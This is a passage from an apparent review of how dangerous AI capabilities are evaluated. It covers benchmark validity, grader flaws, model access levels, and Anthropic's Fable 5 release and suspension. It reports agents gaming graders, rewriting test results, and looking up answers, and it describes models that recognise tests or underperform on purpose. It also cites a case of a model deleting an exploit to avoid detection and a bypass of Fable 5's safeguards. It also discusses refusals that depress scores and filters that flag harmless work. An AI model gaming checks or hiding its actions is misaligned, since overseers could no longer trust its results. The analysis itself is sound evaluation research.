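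The framework keeps the three zones but adapts them to open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. Developers can release a green model in full. For a yellow model, they might give vetted researchers access first, or offer the model through their own servers while they study whether to publish the weights. A red model stays unreleased. Developers should judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of it after further training, because such a group could remove its safeguards and pass the altered version to everyone else. The threshold for a dangerous ability is therefore lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

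That reasoning is sound, but the framework sets no numerical threshold. Developers are expected to weigh the model's abilities, the likely users and the setting against society's capacity to absorb the harm, so two companies could follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Its main example of good practice is one of Z.AI's own products. According to the framework, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This was more cautious than an immediate release, but the account is Z.AI's own, and GLM-5.3 scored close to the best closed models on some hacking tests.

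The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Fudan's experiments count against that choice. The group used open-weight models because an agent that has its own weights can make a copy that no company can switch off.

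## Studies of whether the tests measure what they claim

Since 2025, several research groups have studied whether benchmark scores reflect the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure, and have looked for faults that make scores too high or too low. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low can leave a danger unnoticed, and one that is too high may lead a company to restrict a model that poses little risk.

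### Validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure traits such as personality that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. For the review, 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's paper defined the ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

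About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their test was valid, and 32.4% compared models with people.

A poor choice of questions can undermine validity even if the answer key is perfect. For example, mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which are harder for models.

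The percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general, not hazard tests specifically. They are also approximate, since two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test.

### The Illinois checklist

Agent benchmarks can go wrong in more ways than question sets, because agents can use tools to change their surroundings and a program has to judge the result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits validity into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

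The team, led from the University of Illinois, turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team also used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, the Illinois group's own hacking benchmark.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
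| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests miss important kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without doing any task |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for an attack command without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
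| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites used in the tasks have changed | 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks only that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

Cybench did much better. It met every item on the checklist for task and outcome validity, partly because a flag is hard to guess and every task has a working solution. But it had no safeguards against leaked answers, and its paper reported no measure of statistical significance.

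A clean result on the checklist is only moderately reassuring. Zhu and colleagues also recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, but ten months later researchers at Berkeley published a way to pass almost all of its tasks without solving any.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. The researchers ran it on ten agent benchmarks, including several that developers have used as signs of autonomy risk. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed only a few lines of code that changed every test result to a pass.

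The researchers then had another agent repair the flaws and ran BenchJack again. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, it was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Several other benchmarks were hard to repair because the agent being tested shares an environment with the grader and can alter what the grader reads. Their designers would have to separate the two. A success rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no more shortcuts.

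BenchJack shows what an agent could do, but to find out what agents did when they earned their published scores, researchers have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project led from Princeton University, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, none of which is about hacking. They used an AI tool to search some of the transcripts for particular behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

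On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the tool identified eight cases of an agent finding the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the checks. The eight cases are a small share of the 1,634 transcripts analysed from the three benchmarks, but they could still distort a comparison if one agent accounted for most of them.

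CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found similar behaviour in its hacking tests. Some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges. Others crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI calls the first "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming".

Whether looking up an answer should count as cheating depends on the threat the test is meant to measure. A real attacker's agent could search for a published exploit, so a test of attacks on well-known flaws might reasonably allow searching. But success with a published exploit is no evidence that the agent could attack a flaw nobody had written about.

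Contamination can also happen earlier, when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Researchers look for this by comparing scores on tasks published before and after the model's training data ends. They also try to prevent it by keeping some test items private, as a held-out set. A scaffold can leak answers too. Kapoor and colleagues had already completed their runs when they found that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench gave agents real test items as worked examples. They discarded that scaffold's results.

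Some newer benchmarks were designed to avoid these problems. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the Illinois checklist to its own tests of whether agents can improve on published scientific models. Trial runs revealed shortcuts, so the final version withholds the test data from the agent, uses a separate evaluator to calculate scores, and has another agent check every run for cheating. The paper acknowledges that it still lacks a comparison with human researchers.

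### Errors that hide ability

Faulty tasks can also cause correct work to be marked wrong. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor flagged major faults, such as contradictory instructions, missing software or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for agent benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of any category. Unreliable AI judges were one of the common problems in safety and alignment benchmarks.

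The auditor makes mistakes, so the 25.7% is a rough estimate. Between 41% and 58% of its reports closely matched faults that people had identified, although some of the rest may have been real faults that the people had missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had separately decided to fix. Still, removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which suggests that many of them had made models look less capable than they are.

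Simple arithmetic shows how the two kinds of grading error interact. Suppose a grader rejects a share *a* of correct solutions and accepts a share *b* of failed ones. If the model's true success rate is *p*, its expected score is

*s* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a grader marks 20% of successes as failures (*a*) and 10% of failures as successes (*b*), both invented figures. A weak model with a true success rate of 5% then scores 13.5%, a middling one with 40% scores 38%, and a strong one with 90% scores 73%. The grader makes the weak model look nearly three times as able as it is and the strong one considerably worse. The middling model's score is almost right only because the errors nearly cancel. A perfect model would score 80%, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it could still improve.

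Weak elicitation understates a model's ability even when every task is sound. In the Princeton runs, a scaffold designed for reproducing research papers beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on such tasks. More reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, so testers can't rely on the highest setting to get a model's best performance. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks Kapoor and colleagues analysed, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway.

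Transcripts can also help show why an agent failed, and Britain's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses them alongside success rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about its work. An agent that repeatedly stops one step short of finishing because a tool has failed probably needs a better tool, while one that never understands the problem may lack the ability.

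### When a model recognises the test

Some agents in the Princeton runs searched for the benchmark instead of working on the task, so they had evidently recognised that they were being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave unusually well. It can also get a higher capability score if it remembers the answers or can look them up, or a lower one if it fails on purpose, which it could do if it expects a strong result to bring restrictions.

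Researchers can't correct for these effects with a formula, because they don't know how often a model recognises a test or what it does as a result. Reading transcripts helps only when the model writes its suspicion down. The record may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic of a model that ran an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. More realistic tests would be harder to recognise, but realistic hacking tests can require larger networks, cost more and carry a greater risk of harm if an agent gets out of the test environment.

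### How much of a score is chance

Even a valid test gives an uncertain score, because its tasks are a sample of the many that researchers could have chosen. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the Oxford review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If the tasks are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the 95% margin of error on a test of *n* tasks is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

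For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 points on a test with 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, and about 2.5 points on one with 1,507, the size of CyberGym. A model that scores 50% on the smaller test could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. When two models are compared, the margin on the difference between their scores is √2 times as large if their errors are independent. That is about 3.6 points on the larger test and 22 on the smaller one, where a ten-point lead could easily be luck.

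However, the tasks may not be independent. The software flaws in CyberGym's tasks come from 188 projects, an average of eight per project, and an agent that handles one project's code well may solve several of its tasks. If results within a project were correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure) and every project had the same number of tasks, the 1,507 tasks would contain about as much information as 630 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 3.9 points.

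Adding tasks reduces only this random error. With a grader that rewards doing nothing, a larger benchmark would give a more precise wrong answer.

### Saturation

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. The chapter also cites a review of widely used tests, which found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one mathematics benchmark to 42% in another.

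Hacking tests are also becoming outdated quickly. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, that the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 the company regarded those tests as useless. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so it benefits if people believe this. Harder tests such as ExploitGym have since made it possible to measure some further improvement.

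Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty, then used this ratio, *R*, to calculate an index, exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the whole gap. They counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 were.

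The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of tasks with its square root, so a benchmark with 1,507 tasks has the uncertainty of one with 39. When they used the actual number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. Using the actual number gives smaller uncertainties, so it could only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

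The study also found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. It concludes that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, which is plausible because models can master a task without seeing the answers. But only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant.

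Developers keep reporting results on tests that leave little room to measure further improvement. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined 158 benchmarks used in the technical reports of 117 models. One of the most popular was a 2025 mathematics contest, with scores for 61 models. Their average score, weighted towards the stronger models, was about 89%.

A saturated test can still provide evidence about risk. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a test is valid, scores near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Such a result establishes a minimum ability, so a company can no longer argue that its model lacks that skill. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect results on the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran show that it can solve professional competition puzzles, unless it remembered or looked up the solutions. They don't show how much more it can do,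 or whether another model with a perfect score is more dangerous. The same tasks can still distinguish between smaller models that haven't reached the ceiling, including open-weight ones.

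## What can be concluded from each level of model access

A valid test with a reliable grader can still give a misleading score if the researcher can't reach the model directly. Most university groups test closed models through a public application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its reply. The company runs its own filters, instructions and limits behind the API, and the researcher sees only their combined effect.

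A success through a public API is strong evidence, because another customer with the same kind of account could probably get the same help. A failure is much harder to interpret, because a refusal or a filter may have caused it.

### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks but refuses a random half of the benchmark. It scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, the same as a weaker model that can solve 30% and never refuses. In general, a model that could solve a share *p* of tasks but refuses a random share *r* scores *s* = *p*(1 − *r*). A researcher who has recorded the refusals can recover *p* by dividing *s* by 1 − *r*, which here gives 0.30 / (1 − 0.5) = 60%.

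The correction works only if the refusals are random. Out of 100 tasks, this model refused 50 and solved 30 of the rest. Without assuming that refusals are random, it might have been able to solve all of the refused tasks or none of them, so its ability could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) encountered an extreme version of this problem in *Beyond Success Rate*. They gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench tasks, with a budget of $2.10 per attempt, and counted refusals as failures. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

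| Model | Refused, out of 117 attempts | Success rate | Successes among the other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 110 of 110 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 101 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 89 of 112 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none |

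Luna's success rate is almost 14 points higher than Terra's, but Terra solved all but one of the tasks it didn't refuse. Fable 5's score of zero shows only that it refused. It scored 88.4% on a set of defensive investigations in the same study.

The last column is not a reliable ranking either. The software that detected refusals looked for apologies and statements of inability as well as references to policy, so it may have counted some agents as refusing when they had only given up. It counted all seven of GPT-5.5's failures as refusals, and some of these may be mistakes.

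Refusals also vary with the kind of task. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding flaws in 13 Android applications. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had Anthropic's verified access for security work. When the agents did not have the source code, Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of the runs that called for a malicious app but in only 4.3% of those that called for a remote attack. Using the overall refusal rate to correct both scores would therefore raise the malicious-app score too little and the remote-attack score too much.

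In the malicious-app runs without source code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against seven of the 13 applications and Opus 5 against six. Opus 5 refused in 46.2% of its runs, so this result can't show which model is better at finding flaws. In 11 of the 66 runs with a refusal, the agent still succeeded because it had saved a working attack beforehand or carried on afterwards.

A task's difficulty can also affect whether a model refuses it. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the hard challenges in a test where most models refused almost nothing. If a model mainly refuses hard tasks, dividing by 1 − *r* overstates its ability.

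The same model can refuse far more often in one study than in another. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of its Cybench attempts, but Zhang and colleagues observed no refusals from it in the MobileCybench transcripts they had. The prompt is one possible reason. In BountyBench, o3-high refused far more often in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Codex's built-in instruction to be "safe and helpful". The custom agent's prompt instead described a security expert working on a bug bounty.

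*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies measure a model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, then separately test whether the finished product refuses harmful requests and how easily someone can bypass those safeguards. An outsider with a public API can test the finished product but usually cannot test the model without its safeguards. ExploitGym's researchers could do so for GPT-5.5 only because OpenAI had turned off its filters for them.

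### Filters, limits and changes behind the API

Some filters send a request to a different model instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 could solve 80% of a set of tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve 50%, and the safeguards redirect 40% of the tasks at random. The measured score would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, which is not the score of either model alone.

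Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period, mainly make results less precise. If a limit cuts a study from 400 independent attempts to 100, the margin of error on a 50% success rate grows from about 5 points to about 10. A limit can also allow fewer attempts at each task, so the study can underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

A result can also depend on settings that the researcher's records don't show. Kassianik and colleagues repeated their GPT-5.6 runs after their account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's user verification, but the logs did not record the change. Anyone who reanalysed those logs without the paper could not tell why the two sets of results differed.

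Companies can also change a product without changing its name. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was then withdrawn, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it had returned by 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. Scores from June, July and August could therefore differ even if the underlying model stayed the same. A group halfway through a study when the model was withdrawn could not have finished it under the original conditions.

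Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Academic researchers could do much of this with little effort by reporting the dates of the runs, the exact model identifier, the type of account and the refusal rate.

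Researchers who reach a model through another company also risk testing the wrong model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly serve a cheaper or compressed model, which would invalidate any benchmark run through it. *API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a statistical check for responses the advertised model would be unlikely to produce. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. The tests covered two open-weight models. The method is probably less useful for closed models, because outsiders can't calculate how likely a closed model is to produce a given response.

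### Whether queries are enough

An API user has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). It also lets the researcher train the model further.

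Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone are a poor way to establish what a model can't do. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't study the model separately from its filters. A company that knows the test can adjust how the model answers it without fixing the underlying problem.

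With white-box access, researchers can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a particular answer, instead of searching by trial and error. They can use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model has certain knowledge even if it never expresses it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which is information about a model's training data, development and internal test results.

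Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. They point out that the same training data or design can produce models that behave very differently, so inspecting either can't establish how the finished model behaves. Queries produce evidence about the actual system, as a crash test does for a car. Queries also reveal few trade secrets and let auditors try situations that haven't yet occurred and use the same test on models with different internal designs.

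The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have blind spots and that some audits need more access. But they overstate when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, because a model may recognise a test, and a provider may treat an auditor's account differently from a customer's.

Cen and Alur also explain why the burden of proof matters. They treat an audit as a statistical test of whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a presumption. If auditors must presume that a model meets a requirement, the company benefits from giving them little evidence. If they must presume that it doesn't, the company has a reason to provide more. Failing to reject a presumption doesn't prove it.

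Black-box access is often enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is stronger when the aim is to show that a model lacks one. But white-box methods don't yet solve that problem, and they acknowledge that interpretability tools are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

### Model access, information and time

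The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, matched to three standards mentioned in the code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

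| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, and filters that evaluators can switch off | Grey-box, with word probabilities, filter responses and further training on the evaluators' own data | White-box, with activations and full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, hazardous topics covered in training, and statements about internal test results | Settings used to run the model and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
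| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

Even Level 1 gives evaluators far more access than a public API. They could test a version of the model that was not trained to refuse, which would largely solve the refusal problem. Readers can therefore infer little about what a study could measure from a label such as "black-box" unless the paper lists the actual permissions. Charnock and colleagues also classify most further training as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box.

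Access to word probabilities can make a test much more efficient. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%). An evaluator who can see the probabilities could calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, but only if they already know which answer to look for.

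Evaluators need time to build a suitable scaffold, find out why runs failed and repeat them. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious problems. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A longer period causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version that differs from the one tested.

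More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could examine what had happened, but because they could not query the main model involved, they could not test how readily it would happen again.

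In their proposal, Charnock and colleagues describe Level 2 as giving evaluators more time than Level 1, but their tables list the same minimum time for both. They based the levels on public information, so companies may already grant more access than the levels suggest. When they wrote, no outside evaluator was publicly known to have tried white-box access on a closed model, so the claim that Level 3 would give the most accurate results is based on work with open models.

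### An experiment on what access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access directly. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it had and how large the probe was.

None of the three tested dangerous capabilities. In the first, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. In the second, the probe had to detect when a developer had passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. The third was about lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

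| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data or a larger probe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfair treatment | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 with a larger probe, and by 0.04 to 0.10 with more queries when the probe was large |
| Detecting swapped responses | Accuracy rose from chance by about 0.19 in total | More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped |
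| Detecting lies | Accuracy rose by 0.13 with one internal layer and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | More transcripts added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

Accuracy here is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Unfair treatment is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs more outputs to detect it. But the swapped responses were chosen to look plausible, and a probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance at detecting them, however many queries it had. This result is also evidence against the idea that black-box answers are guaranteed to be faithful.

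In the lie-detection task, more data could partly make up for less access to the model. Accuracy averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, slightly below the 0.92 that a probe reached with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, accuracy reached 0.98. If a company refuses an auditor full access, the auditor might therefore still get most of the benefit from a single layer, at least on this task.

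However, the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie, in which the model had instructions to deceive. With full access and the most data, accuracy fell from 0.99 on that kind to an average of 0.67 on others. Accuracy on one of the new kinds was close to chance, and more access lowered it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had picked up details specific to their training examples. An auditor looking for a model that deliberately fails a capability test would face the same difficulty, because nobody has a large set of confirmed examples from the model in question.

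The experiment supports only the conclusion that the value of access depends on the question, and that some questions need very little access. It gives no estimate of how much white-box access would improve a test of hacking or biology. Goyal and colleagues also chart the best of 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test data, so an auditor should expect worse results than those charted.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

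Researchers can get white-box access without anyone's permission by using an open-weight model. They can keep the same version indefinitely, run it as often as their computers allow, and examine its activations. No company can add a filter halfway through the study, and other groups can repeat the work on an identical copy.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also modify them to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Casper and colleagues explain that harmful abilities developers try to train out of a model can return after further training on a few examples. This kind of test gives a better idea of what a determined user could get from the model. It needs careful controls, because the extra training might teach the model a new skill instead of uncovering an old one.

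This is the best evidence available for judging the risk from the open-weight model itself. It is much less reliable as evidence about a closed model, whose developer may have used different training data, methods and safeguards. Even the four open-weight models in the lie-detection experiment differed from one another. Accuracy using only the text of the replies ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and deeper layers kept adding useful information only for Mistral.

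Closed models are also often stronger. In the malicious-app runs without source code, GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model in MobileCybench, succeeded against two of the 13 applications, compared with seven for GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger closed model can probably carry out an attack that GLM-5.2 can, unless its safeguards stop it, but a failure by GLM-5.2 is almost no evidence that the stronger model would fail. Experiments on open-weight models are therefore useful for developing methods and showing what attackers can already do, but they can't establish that a more capable closed model is safe.

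## How companies and governments control researchers' access

Anyone who wants to test a leading closed model needs permission. The company can restrict that permission, and a government can cancel it. Both happened to users of Claude Fable 5 within four days of its release in June 2026.

### The release of Fable 5 and its hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend widely used software. Fable 5's filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model (distillation). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

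Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Under the system card's original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes and Anthropic has since replaced, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

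Anthropic had disclosed the policy on one of the card's 319 pages, but nobody could tell when it applied to them. For researchers, a hidden limit is worse than a refusal because it produces a low score that looks genuine, whereas they can count refusals and estimate their effect on a score. Tests of how well a model can do AI research would have been the most affected, because Anthropic was weakening the ability they measure.

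Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the criticism began within hours and came from safety specialists as well as Anthropic's usual opponents. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert considers the secrecy a greater breach of trust than the restriction. Lambert had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and argues that it should have set up a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards.

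Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that it set the limits for safety, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker protections. It also noted that its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The limits therefore served both commercial and safety interests, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

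On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, and it revised the system card the next day. It kept the limits but made them visible. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model now answers requests that trigger the filter. Customers who use the API get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they choose to have another model answer. A tester can at least record such a refusal. Visible filters can still obstruct ordinary academic work. One reader of Lambert's post complained that Fable 5 had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning.

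### The US order and the shutdown

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, believes the government's real aim was a complete shutdown, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*.

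The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, had prompted the directive. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

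If those results are right, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also read Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would be a legitimate national security concern. That argument depends on how much a bypass unlocks, and this one seems to have unlocked very little.

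Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They argued that the order would slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Mozilla, for instance, had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox.

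The signatories were mainly concerned with defence, but the order also set a bad precedent for research. A rule based on nationality would be very hard for a university laboratory to follow, since members of the same team often hold different passports. The order also gave people a reason not to report weaknesses in safeguards, because every customer lost the model within days of Amazon's researchers reporting one.

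### How access returned

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

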